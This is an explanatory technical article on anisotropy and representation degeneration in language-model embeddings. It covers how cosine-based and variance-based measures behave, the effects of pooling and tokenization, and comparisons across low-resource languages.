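# Anisotropy and Representation Degeneration in Language Models, and Their Effect on Languages Outside the Pretraining Data

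## What are anisotropy and representation degeneration, and which languages are out of distribution?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text, mostly by predicting hidden or upcoming words. It represents pieces of text as vectors, which are lists of numbers. *Anisotropy* is the uneven spread of these vectors over the directions of their space. In many models the vectors crowd so closely together that those of two unrelated sentences are almost alike. *Representation degeneration* is a result of training in which vectors crowd together and use little of the available space. This matters for multilingual models because the crowding tends to be worse in languages with little text in the training data, which are also the languages in which models perform worst.

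### From a sentence to a vector

Take the sentence "The cat sat on the mat". A tokenizer, a fixed program that belongs to the model, cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a set vocabulary. The model then looks up a stored vector for each token, its input embedding. At this stage "mat" has the same vector in every sentence. (Models also use output embeddings, stored vectors that serve to score each vocabulary item as a prediction.)

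The vectors next pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous vectors of that token and other tokens in the text. This new vector, called a hidden state, depends on context, so "mat" after "sat on the" gets a different hidden state from "mat" in a sentence about wrestling. The base version of BERT, a model Google released in 2018, has twelve layers, and each hidden state is a list of 768 numbers.

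To compare whole sentences, researchers need one vector per sentence. The usual way to get it is mean pooling, which averages the hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$ of the sentence's $n$ tokens at some chosen layer:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, tokenize a sentence, run the model on it, and average the hidden states, leaving out special tokens such as the markers for the start and end of the text. Ordinary pretraining does not optimise this average for anything, so it may not be a good summary of the sentence.

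### The narrow cone

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. If vectors were spread evenly over all directions, the cosines of random pairs would average 0, but in language models the average is often far higher. The vectors are usually pictured as a narrow cone, all starting at the origin and pointing into the same small region.

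A shared component is enough to produce the cone. Suppose that every vector is the sum of a common part of length 2 and an individual part of length 1, and that the individual parts are perpendicular to the common part and to one another. Any two of these vectors have a cosine of 4/5, even though their individual parts are unrelated. Something similar happens in real models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) plots sentence embeddings from layer 18 of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The points form a narrow cone set off from the origin, and removing the two strongest directions spreads them out much more evenly.

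Wagh and Singh (2026) report an extreme case in *Lost in State Space*. They studied Mamba-130M, a small model that compresses a text into a state that it updates token by token. The first eight numbers of the final states for "The cat sat on the mat" and "Quantum entanglement defies classical intuition" differed only in the third or fourth decimal place. Over ten sentences on unrelated subjects, the average cosine similarity between their states was 0.9999, an angle of less than one degree. A classifier trained on such states to separate acceptable from unacceptable English sentences put all 1,043 validation sentences in the same class.

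Mean-pooling the same model's token outputs gave an average cosine of 0.45 over those ten sentences and 0.997 over the 1,500 sentence pairs of a similarity benchmark. A figure for "the anisotropy of Mamba" therefore means little unless the reader knows which vectors and texts it was computed from.

The cosine between two words also has to be compared with the average for random pairs. Bihani and Rayz (2021), in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, give the example of two words with a cosine of 0.9. These words would count as highly similar in an evenly spread space, but where random words average 0.95, they are less similar than an average random pair.

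### A property of vectors and a result of training

Anisotropy is a measurable property of any set of vectors, whatever produced them. Representation degeneration is a claim about how the vectors became anisotropic. A set with a high average cosine similarity is anisotropic by that measure, but concluding that training wasted space the model could have used requires a further argument about what training did and what the model lost as a result. Many papers treat a high average cosine similarity as degeneration without making that argument.

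The term "representation degeneration" comes from Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. They trained an English-to-German translation model and examined its word embeddings, which the model used for both input and output. Almost all pairs of words had a positive cosine, and the embeddings formed a narrow cone in a two-dimensional plot. They also plotted embeddings from Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, and the class vectors of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Both sets spread widely around the origin. Gao and colleagues attributed the narrow cone to the training objective, which pushes the embeddings of rare words away from most hidden states and so towards one another. They argued that this crowding limits what a model can express.

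*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) examined hidden states instead of stored embeddings, and was among the first papers to show how anisotropic they are. It studied ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, which date from 2018 and 2019 and are now of historical interest. For each layer, Ethayarajh averaged the cosine similarity over 1,000 randomly drawn words in context. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the twelfth and last layer. BERT and ELMo also grew more anisotropic towards the top, but less regularly, with BERT's last layer much less anisotropic than the one before it. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds word vectors from characters and ignores context, was not anisotropic.

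In the higher layers of all three models, a word's vectors also varied more between contexts. Because the two trends occurred together, Ethayarajh suggested that anisotropy is inherent in adapting vectors to context, or at least a by-product of it. This explanation treats anisotropy as less of a problem than Gao and colleagues' explanation for word embeddings did. Ethayarajh also noted that these models had greatly improved results on many tasks despite their anisotropy, but still proposed penalizing it during training in the hope of better results.

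Newer models are no less anisotropic. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that the average cosine similarity between unrelated questions is 0.98 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.94 in the later Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Holmström and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.99 between random hidden states of Qwen3-8B.

They also found an average cosine of 0.99 in OPT-6.7B, an older and mostly English model from Meta. At the layers they examined, two directions held 98% of the variance of Qwen3-8B's hidden states, while the same share took 3,477 directions in OPT-6.7B. The two models are equally anisotropic by average cosine but very different by the spread of their variance, so calling a model anisotropic is informative only if the measure is given.

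### Degrees of exposure to a language

A language is out of distribution for a model when its text differs greatly from the text in the pretraining data. This is a matter of degree and depends on the model. French, for example, is one of six languages that Hugging Face's SmolLM3 supports natively, whereas OPT's training data includes languages other than English only as incidental content of web pages.

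Most multilingual models cover English and Spanish well. A low-resource language is one the developers included, but with little text. Other languages are in the pretraining data only by accident, and some are absent. A language counts as *unseen* if the developers did not deliberately include it, even though the data may contain traces of it.

Such traces can be substantial. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language identifier over six supposedly English corpora used for models such as BERT, RoBERTa and T5. They estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. Although these amounts were tiny as percentages, parts of speech could be predicted more accurately from RoBERTa's frozen vectors in languages with more stray text, with a rank correlation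 of 0.59 for the smaller version of the model and 0.67 for the larger. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.) Text in unintended languages can also get into deliberately multilingual data, such as the corpus of 46 chosen languages behind the model BLOOM.

It is therefore hard to show that a real language is completely absent from the pretraining data. *Rashid* (2026) avoids this problem by enciphering well-resourced languages. The resulting artificial languages do not appear in the data and have no relatives from which words could carry over. However, an enciphered language keeps the grammar of its source, so it cannot stand in for a real language with unusual features.

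Outsiders can rarely check where a language falls, because developers seldom publish their language mixtures. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual scoring of AI companies' disclosures, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) list training data among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, applied the index's criteria to the documentation of 41 model releases. Only two met the criterion for language composition, which requires the share of every language that makes up at least 1% of the data and the method of labelling languages. Meta's Llama 3.1 failed because its report describes a tool that identifies 176 languages but does not give their proportions. None of the 14 releases with open data and code passed, although outsiders could in principle count the languages in those corpora. Even full compliance would provide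 little information about low-resource languages, since most of them make up well below 1% of the data.

Researchers therefore use the size of some public corpus as a stand-in for exposure. Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, sort 30 languages into five tiers by the number of characters in MADLAD-400, a large multilingual collection of web text:

| Tier | Characters in MADLAD-400 | Languages |
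|---|---|---|
| Very high | over 200 billion | English, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch |
| High | 5 to 200 billion | Estonian, Turkish, Swedish, Finnish, Danish, Norwegian, Lithuanian, Latvian |
| Medium | 500 million to 5 billion | Afrikaans, Kiswahili, Kinyarwanda, Hausa, Amharic |
| Low | 100 to 500 million | isiXhosa, chiShona, isiZulu, Igbo, Yorùbá, Sesotho |
| Very low | under 100 million | Oromo, Luganda, Ewe, Twi, Lingala, Wolof |

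The stand-in is reasonable for ranking languages, since most developers take their training data from the same web. But it cannot show whether a particular model's data contain a little Wolof, either deliberately or by accident, or none.

It also matters whether a new language shares a script with the pretraining languages. If it does, the tokenizer can build its words from familiar fragments, some of which may carry useful meaning. An unfamiliar script doesn't provide this help. Blevins and Zettlemoyer found that BERT and T5 replaced much of the text in some non-Latin scripts with a placeholder for unknown input, so the content was lost before the first layer.

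Ranking languages by data size can mislead when their scripts differ, as Amharic shows. It was the only one of the 30 languages in Meyer and Buys's study not written in Latin script, and it shared no tokens with the others. Its geometry consistently differed from what its data-size tier would predict. Careful studies distinguish between unseen languages and unseen scripts. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) tests unseen languages whose scripts occur in its pretraining data (Arabic and French) and others whose scripts do not (Bengali and Greek). *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) selects test languages by their measured distance from the pretraining languages that use the same script, and includes languages in unseen scripts as a separate case.

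### Three things called zero-shot performance

"Zero-shot" means that the model gets no examples of the task in the test language. The model may still have been exposed to the language, which is why Blevins and Zettlemoyer object to the term when a model has learned some of the language from stray text. Researchers use "zero-shot" for three different procedures.

In *zero-shot cross-lingual transfer*, researchers train a model further on a task in one language, nearly always English, and test it on the same task in others. Holmström and colleagues did this with 21 models on five tasks, including reading comprehension and topic classification, in up to nine languages besides English. The extra training changes the model's weights, so it can in principle compensate for awkward geometry in the model's representations.

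In *zero-shot prompting*, the model receives an instruction and a question without worked examples, and its predictions are taken as the answer. Its weights don't change. Meyer and Buys test models this way on IrokoBench, a set of human-translated tasks in African languages that covers inference, knowledge questions and mathematics. They also test few-shot prompting, which adds five or eight worked examples.

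*Sentence retrieval* uses the model's embeddings to match sentences with their translations. Hämmerl and colleagues test this on Tatoeba, a collection that pairs sentences in 36 languages with English translations. They compute mean-pooled embeddings from layer 8, pick the candidate with the highest cosine similarity for each sentence, and count how often it is the right translation. Because cosine similarity alone determines the match, a distorted geometry can cause errors directly. In transfer and prompting, the hidden states go through further computation before there is an answer, so a cosine near 1 may do no harm if the small remaining differences are still usable. Applying retrieval results to transfer or prompting therefore requires a separate argument.

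Crowded vectors and poor results tend to occur in the same languages. The crowding may cause the poor results, because a model has less information to distinguish different Wolof sentences if their vectors nearly coincide. But scarce data could cause both, with the crowding as a symptom of a language that the model never learned properly. Correlations across languages cannot decide between these explanations, because both predict them. A better test is to spread the vectors out without adding any text in the language. This should improve performance if crowding causes the poor results, but leave it about the same if scarce data causes both.

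## What does the average cosine similarity between sentence embeddings measure?

Most evidence that a language's vectors are crowded consists of one number, the average cosine. To compute it for sentences, a researcher gathers sentences in one language, turns each into a sentence embedding at a chosen layer, draws random pairs and averages their cosine similarities. Hämmerl and colleagues write this as

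$$A(f_\ell) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\{x,y\}\in S}\cos\big(f_\ell(x), f_\ell(y)\big)$$

where $S$ is a set of $m$ random sentence pairs and $f_\ell(x)$ is the embedding of sentence $x$ at layer $\ell$. They adapted a formula for pairs of tokens by Timkey and van Schijndel in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021).

The number of pairs differs widely between papers. Meyer and Buys draw 1,000 pairs of tokens per layer, Holmström and colleagues 5,000 pairs of hidden states, and Timkey and van Schijndel 500,000 pairs of tokens. Noise in samples of 1,000 can explain only small disagreements between published figures, although Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, suspect that it is why the figures disagree. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the average of 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03, and usually much less. The choice of tokens can change the average much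 more. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine above 0.99 between tokens that open a text, but only 0.62 between tokens in other positions.

Whether a value is high depends on the number of dimensions. If vectors are spread evenly over all directions in $d$ dimensions, the cosines of individual pairs vary around 0 with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) uses this variation as a baseline. In 16 dimensions, one pair in twenty exceeds 0.41 by chance. In BERT's 768 dimensions, one in twenty exceeds 0.06, so an average of even 0.3 is far above what evenly spread vectors would produce.

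### A shared direction

The average over all pairs has a simple closed form. Divide each of $n$ vectors by its length to get unit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_n$, and let $\bar u$ be their mean. The cosine of two of the original vectors is the dot product of their unit vectors, and squaring the sum of the unit vectors produces every such product:

$$\Big\|\sum_i u_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_i \|u_i\|^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} u_i\cdot u_j$$

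The left side equals $n^2\|\bar u\|^2$, and the first sum on the right equals $n$. The last sum runs over $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, so the average cosine is

$$A = \frac{n^2\|\bar u\|^2 - n}{n(n-1)} = \frac{n\|\bar u\|^2 - 1}{n-1}$$

For large $n$, the average cosine similarity is almost exactly $\|\bar u\|^2$, the squared length of the mean unit vector. The mean is close to zero when the vectors' directions cancel out and stays long when they share a direction. An average cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a mean of length 0.995.

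The formula also makes sampling unnecessary, because a running sum of the unit vectors is enough. Liu and Shu (2026) used it in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* to compute exact monthly averages over 6.06 million Reddit comments. They also split the average cosine into contributions from perpendicular directions. For mean-pooled embeddings from DeBERTa, an encoder not trained to compare sentences, one direction contributed 99.9% of the average.

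Some papers report the same quantity as two different measures. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) gives two "complementary" measures of anisotropy: the average cosine, and the length of the mean embedding divided by the mean length of the embeddings. Across the layers of CodeLlama, the average cosine ranges from 0.74 to 0.97 and the ratio from 0.85 to 0.99. Squaring the two ratios gives 0.72 and 0.98, close to the average cosines, as the formula implies when the embeddings have similar lengths.

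The total variance of the unit vectors, meaning their mean squared distance from $\bar u$, is $1-\|\bar u\|^2$, so a high average cosine means that the directions vary little in total. The average cosine does not measure how this variation is divided among the dimensions.

The vectors (3, 1), (3, −1), (4, 0) and (2, 0) illustrate the difference. The first two have a cosine of 0.80, the last two a cosine of 1, and the four remaining pairs a cosine of about 0.95, so the average is 0.93. The formula gives the same result. The mean unit vector is (0.974, 0) and its squared length is 0.949, so the average is (4 × 0.949 − 1)/3 = 0.93.

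Subtracting the mean of the four vectors, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Two pairs now point in opposite directions and four are perpendicular, so the average cosine falls to −0.33. The subtraction moves the points relative to the origin but doesn't change the distances between them or their variance, which is still 0.5 along each axis.

The average cosine would be −0.33 for any four vectors that have equal lengths after their mean is subtracted. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves that for $K$ such vectors it is exactly $-1/(K-1)$, or about −0.001 for a thousand vectors. The centred vectors sum to zero, so the dot products between different vectors must cancel the squared lengths. Abrahao withdraws an earlier claim that such values are evidence of structure that language models learn. If the lengths differ, the average cosine can deviate from this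 formula, but it usually stays near 0 in large samples. An average cosine near 0 after subtracting the mean therefore does not show that the remaining variation is spread evenly across directions.

A cloud can also be very uneven and still have a low average cosine. Rudman and colleagues drew points from two-dimensional normal distributions centred on the origin, with a variance of 1 along one axis and 1, 3 or 75 along the other. At 75, the points lie almost on a line. The average cosine is near 0 in all three cases because the cloud extends equally far in opposite directions, so positive and negative cosines cancel.

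Rudman and colleagues conclude that the average cosine does not measure isotropy, and *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) repeats the objection. They define a distribution as isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction, regardless of its mean. The dispute is partly about how to define isotropy. The average cosine is still worth reporting because a shared direction affects any method that uses raw cosines, such as sentence retrieval, but it cannot support claims about how many dimensions a model uses.

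### Pooling and the number of tokens

Mean pooling raises the average cosine by itself. Suppose that each hidden state is the sum of a shared mean $\mu$, with squared length $a^2$, and the token's own variation, with total variance $v$ over all dimensions. Averaging $L$ tokens leaves $\mu$ unchanged. If the variations of the tokens are independent, it shrinks their total variance to $v/L$. In a space with many dimensions, what remains of the variation in one sentence is almost perpendicular to what remains in another. The dot product of two sentence embeddings is then close to $a^2$, and the squared length of each is close to $a^2 + v/L$, so

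$$A_{\text{sentence}} \approx \frac{a^2}{a^2 + v/L}$$

*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (Mitra and Kumar, 2026) derives a general version for two texts of different lengths. The next table shows how strongly the result depends on $L$.

| Assumption | Single tokens | Sentences of 20 tokens | Sentences of 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v = a^2$, independent tokens | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
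| $v = 35a^2$, independent tokens | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| $v = a^2$, correlation of 0.1 between tokens in a sentence | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

This affects comparisons between languages because fertility, the average number of tokens per word, differs between them. Mitra and Kumar cite measurements in which the same sentence takes 1.5 to 5 times as many tokens in some languages as in English. If a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in another language, the other language will look more anisotropic at the sentence level even if the hidden states have the same geometry in both.

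Fertility also depends on the tokenizer. On one set of Turkish exam questions, Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026), in *MoganBert-TR*, counted 1.94 tokens per word with the tokenizer of XLM-R, a multilingual encoder from 2019, and 1.57 with one they built for Turkish. So two models can rank languages differently just because their tokenizers differ.

In Mitra and Kumar's formula, sentence length matters most at intermediate levels of anisotropy, although they write that its effect grows with anisotropy. The average cosine is 0 at every length if there is no shared mean, and 1 at every length if there is no individual variation. For sentences of ordinary length, the effect is largest when single tokens look almost isotropic. With an average cosine of 0.03 between tokens, going from 20 to 60 tokens raises the average cosine between sentences from 0.36 to 0.63. Mitra and Kumar's own simulation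 used random vectors in 4,096 dimensions with $a^2 = 100$ and $v = 4{,}096$, which implies an average cosine of only 0.02 between tokens. The pooled cosine still followed length as the formula predicts, although no language was involved.

The assumption of independence is a strong one. The tokens of a sentence have a common subject and affect each other's hidden states, and fragments of one word are probably more alike than separate words. If the variations of any two tokens in a sentence have a correlation $\rho$, the term $v/L$ becomes

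$$\frac{v\,(1 + (L-1)\rho)}{L}$$

As $L$ grows, this approaches $\rho v$ rather than zero, so splitting the same words into more fragments adds less than the simple formula suggests.

In experiments on real text, the average cosine also tends to rise with text length, but less than the formula for independent tokens predicts. Liu and Shu took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With mean-pooled DeBERTa embeddings, the average cosine rose steadily from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, whereas the formula would give a rise from 0.904 to 0.993. They also tested two encoders trained to compare sentences. The average rose from 0.452 to 0.612 for one and stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 for the other, without a clear trend.

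Length also affects comparisons across languages. Mitra and Kumar computed the cosine between English sentences and their translations in the 2023 model Mistral-7B. The ratio of their token counts accounted for 23% of the variance in these cosines for French and 33% for German. This result is for translations, not random pairs. Translations that differ greatly in length from the original may also be freer, so differences in content could explain part of the result.

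Differences in length are greater among programming languages. In Diera and colleagues' data, solutions to programming problems average about 280 characters in Python and 1,700 in Rust. In one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder, the rank correlation between a programming language's code length and its similarity to English problem descriptions was 0.96 in absolute value. In StarEncoder, a smaller model, the correlation never exceeded 0.23. The effect of length therefore has to be checked for each model, because a correction that works for one may be wrong for another.

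### Outlier dimensions

The shared direction sometimes lies almost entirely along one coordinate, an *outlier dimension*, whose values are consistently far larger than the others'. A common criterion is a magnitude of more than three or five times the standard deviation over all dimensions. To find how much each coordinate matters, Timkey and van Schijndel use the fact that a cosine is a sum over coordinates:

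$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Each term of this sum, averaged over many random pairs, is one dimension's contribution to the average cosine. In layer 11 of XLNet, a model from 2019, one of 768 dimensions accounted for 99.6% of an average cosine of 0.98 between tokens. In layer 11 of BERT, one dimension accounted for 88% of an average of 0.51. In the older Word2Vec vectors, the largest contribution from any dimension was 3% of an average of 0.13.

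Hämmerl and colleagues found that a well-known outlier in XLM-R, dimension 588, contributes 0.89 of the average cosine similarity of 0.99 between sentence embeddings in the final layer, and 0.77 of 0.92 in layer 8. Deleting it would lower the averages by less than these amounts, because deletion also shortens the vectors and cosine similarity is relative to length. If the dimension is nearly constant across sentences, about 0.11 of each vector's squared length remains in the final layer. Dividing the remaining 0.10 of the cosine by 0.11 gives a new average of roughly 0.9. For layer 8, the same calculation gives 0.15/0.23, or about 0.65. XLM-R's sentence embeddings would thus remain strongly anisotropic by average cosine even without their largest outlier.

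The average cosine can be high without an outlier dimension. In the final layer of multilingual BERT, Hämmerl and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.61 between sentence embeddings, but no single dimension contributed more than 0.03. The direction the embeddings share is spread over many coordinates. Rotating the coordinate system would leave the average cosine unchanged but could create or remove outlier dimensions, so the two phenomena are distinct, though they can occur together.

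An outlier dimension can affect cosines in two ways, depending on whether its mean or its variance is large. If its value is large but nearly constant, it pushes all cosines towards 1, but the other dimensions still largely determine which pairs are more similar. If its value varies a lot, the outlier dimension determines which pairs are more similar, even if its mean is zero and it adds nothing to the average cosine.

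In some layers of BERT, XLNet and GPT-2, cosine similarity mostly reflects a few dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dimensions that contribute most to cosine similarity and correlated the cosines of the same token pairs before and after. When they removed one dimension, the two sets of cosines shared only 5% of their variance in layer 11 of BERT and only 3% in the last layer of XLNet. In the last layer of GPT-2, the shared variance was 82% after they removed one dimension but 23% after they removed three.

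The models may hardly use those coordinates to predict words. Timkey and van Schijndel also set single coordinates to zero and measured how much the models' word predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine had very little effect on predictions. In BERT, the gap between a coordinate's contribution to the cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller. An average cosine near 1 can therefore come from a coordinate that is almost irrelevant to prediction. However, these were English models, and the finding does not extend to retrieval, where the outlier is part of the similarity score.

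### Measures of spread

The main alternatives to the average cosine describe how vectors spread over directions. Most start from principal components, which are perpendicular directions through the mean of the vectors, ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. Let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ be the variances along these directions.

The oldest of the alternatives does not centre the vectors. *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015) studied a model of word choice with the normalising sum

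$$Z(c) = \sum_x \exp(c\cdot x)$$

over all word vectors $x$. If the vectors spread uniformly, this sum is about the same for most directions $c$. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, turned this into an isotropy score, the smallest value of $Z(c)$ over all unit vectors $c$ divided by the largest. Because checking every direction is impossible, researchers in practice try only the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$, where the rows of $X$ are the vectors. These are the principal directions measured from the origin.

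This *partition score* shares a weakness with the average cosine. Shifting the whole cloud changes the score, because $Z(c)$ grows when $c$ points towards the mean of the vectors. For the four vectors in the plane, the score is 0.05 before centring and 1 after. The score also depends on the units. The centred cloud with variances of 75 and 1 has a score near 0, but shrinking all its vectors by a factor of 100 raises the score above 0.99 without changing the cloud's shape.

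IsoScore depends only on the shape of the variance. Rudman and colleagues compute it as follows. They list the variances along the principal components, rescale the list to length $\sqrt d$, and measure its distance from a list of $d$ ones, which stands for perfectly even variance. Dividing by the largest possible distance gives the isotropy defect $\delta$, and the score is

$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{\big(d - \delta^2(d-\sqrt d)\big)^2 - d}{d(d-1)}$$

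*Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) shows that the defect depends only on the angle between the observed list of variances and the ideal one. Substituting the definition of $\delta$ simplifies the formula considerably:

$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{PR - 1}{d-1}, \qquad PR = \frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

$PR$ is the *participation ratio*, a common measure of effective dimensionality. It equals 1 if all variance lies along one direction and $d$ if the variance is the same along every direction. IsoScore is therefore this ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) computes the participation ratio of text embeddings after subtracting their mean, because otherwise the mean direction dominates the result.

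Holmström and colleagues define effective dimensionality differently, as the number of principal components needed to retain 98% of the variance. This number can be far larger than the participation ratio, which mainly reflects the strongest directions. If one direction holds half the variance and a thousand others share the rest equally, the participation ratio is about 4, but retaining 98% of the variance takes 961 directions. A model with one high-variance outlier dimension can therefore score close to zero on IsoScore even if hundreds of other dimensions carry usable differences.

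The following table compares the measures on the two examples.

| Measure | Four vectors, original | Four vectors, centred | Centred cloud with variances 75 and 1 | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0.93 | −0.33 | about 0 | Shared direction |
| Partition score | 0.05 | 1 | near 0, depending on units | Shared direction, uneven variance and scale |
| IsoScore | 1 | 1 | 0.03 | Uneven variance |
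| Participation ratio | 2 | 2 | 1.03 | Uneven variance |
| Components for 98% of variance | 2 | 2 | 1 | Number of directions with noticeable variance |

Real models can score very low on IsoScore. *BERT-JEPA* (Gillin, Lalani and colleagues, 2026) found that one direction held 78% of the variance in XLM-R's hidden state for the start-of-text token, a state some researchers use as a sentence embedding. The participation ratio then cannot exceed 1.64, so IsoScore stays below 0.001. At such low values, even consistent differences between languages are hard to see.

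IsoScore also needs more data than the average cosine. For normally distributed vectors, a sample of $N$ yields a participation ratio $PR_N$ of about

$$\frac{1}{PR_N} \approx \frac{1}{PR} + \frac{1}{N}$$

A perfectly isotropic cloud in 4,096 dimensions would score only about 0.55 with 5,000 tokens, the sample size Meyer and Buys use. The bias hardly matters when the true ratio is as small as 10, but it can be serious if one language has only a few hundred sentences and another has thousands.

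Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B have equal average cosines but very different spreads of variance, and two Turkish encoders trained by Yılmaz and colleagues show a similar pattern. The encoders had the same architecture and corpus, but one learned only to fill in masked words, while the other spent the first quarter of its training predicting the next word. Their raw average cosines were 0.97 and 0.96, but the strongest direction held 28% of the variance in the first model and 12% in the second. The second model also ranked the correct passage first for 11% of search queries, compared with 3% for the first. This doesn't prove that the concentration of variance caused the difference in retrieval, since the training objective may have changed much else.

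### Comparing languages

A fair comparison between languages uses sentences with the same content. Otherwise, a difference in average cosine could come from one language's sample being all news and another's all religious texts. Meyer and Buys avoid this by taking their sentences from FLORES, a collection of sentences translated into many languages. Every language should also contribute the same number of sentences.

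Parallel text does not equalise length, because the tokenizer may split the same sentence into three times as many tokens in one language as in another. Choosing sentences with equal token counts would undo the pairing, since it would favour long sentences in English and short ones in the language with more tokens per word. Filtering by a broad length range matches length only roughly. Diera and colleagues kept solutions of 200 to 800 characters, but average solution length still differed by a factor of up to 1.6 between programming languages.

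Mitra and Kumar suggest equalising the pooled length instead. One way is to run the model on whole sentences and then average the same number of randomly chosen tokens, say 15, from each. This preserves the content and the context. The average cosine between single tokens from different sentences is a useful second check, since pooling does not affect it. If a gap between two languages appears in ordinary sentence embeddings but in neither of these checks, token counts are the likely cause.

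The effect of length can also be estimated directly. Liu and Shu cut comments from a single pool to the lengths observed in different groups and months, so that only length could differ. This reproduced 78% of a difference between two political groups that an earlier study had interpreted as a change in what people were saying. The same method can be applied to languages by cutting English text to the token counts of each other language and recomputing the average cosine. Any rise is then due to length, because the text is still English.

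Measurements should cover several layers, including the one the task uses, because a single layer can exaggerate or hide a difference between languages. In XLM-R, Hämmerl and colleagues found different outlier dimensions in different layers. In the final layer, dimension 588 pushes the average cosine so close to 1 that it can hardly differ between languages.

Centring requires the most care because it can mean two things. If researchers subtract each language's own mean, the average cosine falls to about 0 in every language, so comparing languages by it is pointless. The useful measures are then IsoScore or the participation ratio, and the gap between the cosines of translations and those of random pairs. If researchers subtract one common mean for all languages, the average cosines still differ, but the differences partly reflect how far each language lies from the common mean.

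Subtracting a common mean before computing cosines can even reverse a real difference. Liu and Shu re-analysed an experiment in which people wrote short stories with or without an idea from an AI model. By raw cosine, the stories written with AI ideas were more alike under all three encoders tested. After Liu and Shu subtracted the mean of all stories, the same stories appeared less alike under all three. They lay closer to the mean, so subtracting it left only small, random remainders, which cosine similarity weighted as heavily as longer vectors because it ignores length. Liu and Shu therefore prefer measures that do not rescale the vectors after centring, such as the average squared distance of each text from the mean of its own group. The same reversal could happen to a language that lies close to the multilingual mean.

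## Why do trained models' vectors crowd into a narrow range of directions?

A high average cosine means that vectors share a direction, so an explanation of the crowding must identify what moves many of them the same way. Researchers have attributed the crowding to the training loss, to the optimiser, which updates the weights based on the loss, and to self-attention, through which a Transformer's hidden states draw on one another. The first two act on token embeddings, and the third acts on hidden states.

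### The push on rare tokens

To predict a token, a language model takes the dot product of the final hidden state $h$ with each output embedding $w_i$ and turns the results into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(w_i\cdot h)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j\cdot h)}$$

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_t$, where $t$ is the target, the token that actually occurs in the text. Its gradient with respect to an output embedding is $(p_i - 1)h$ for the target and $p_i h$ for every other token. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the embeddings by

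$$\Delta w_t = +\eta\,(1-p_t)\,h, \qquad \Delta w_i = -\eta\, p_i\, h \quad (i \neq t)$$

Each training step moves the target token's vector towards the hidden state $h$ and all other tokens' vectors away from it. Gao and colleagues based their explanation on how rarely most tokens are the target. Even "is" makes up only about 1% of the words in their English–German data. Nearly all of a rare token's updates therefore push it along $-h$. If the hidden states share a direction, these pushes add up, and all rare tokens drift the same way.

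Suppose that two hidden states, (3, 1) and (3, −1), occur equally often, and that two tokens with output embeddings (0, 1) and (0, −1) are never the target. The tokens start with a cosine of −1. Let $\eta$ be 0.1 and, for simplicity, let $p$ stay at 0.01. One step on each hidden state moves both tokens by

$$-0.001 \times \big[(3, 1) + (3, -1)\big] = (-0.006,\ 0)$$

After 500 such pairs of steps, the tokens are at (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and their cosine is 0.8. In real training, $p$ falls as the tokens move away, so the drift slows but does not reverse. If the hidden states were (3, 1) and (−3, −1) instead, the two pushes would cancel and the tokens would stay where they were.

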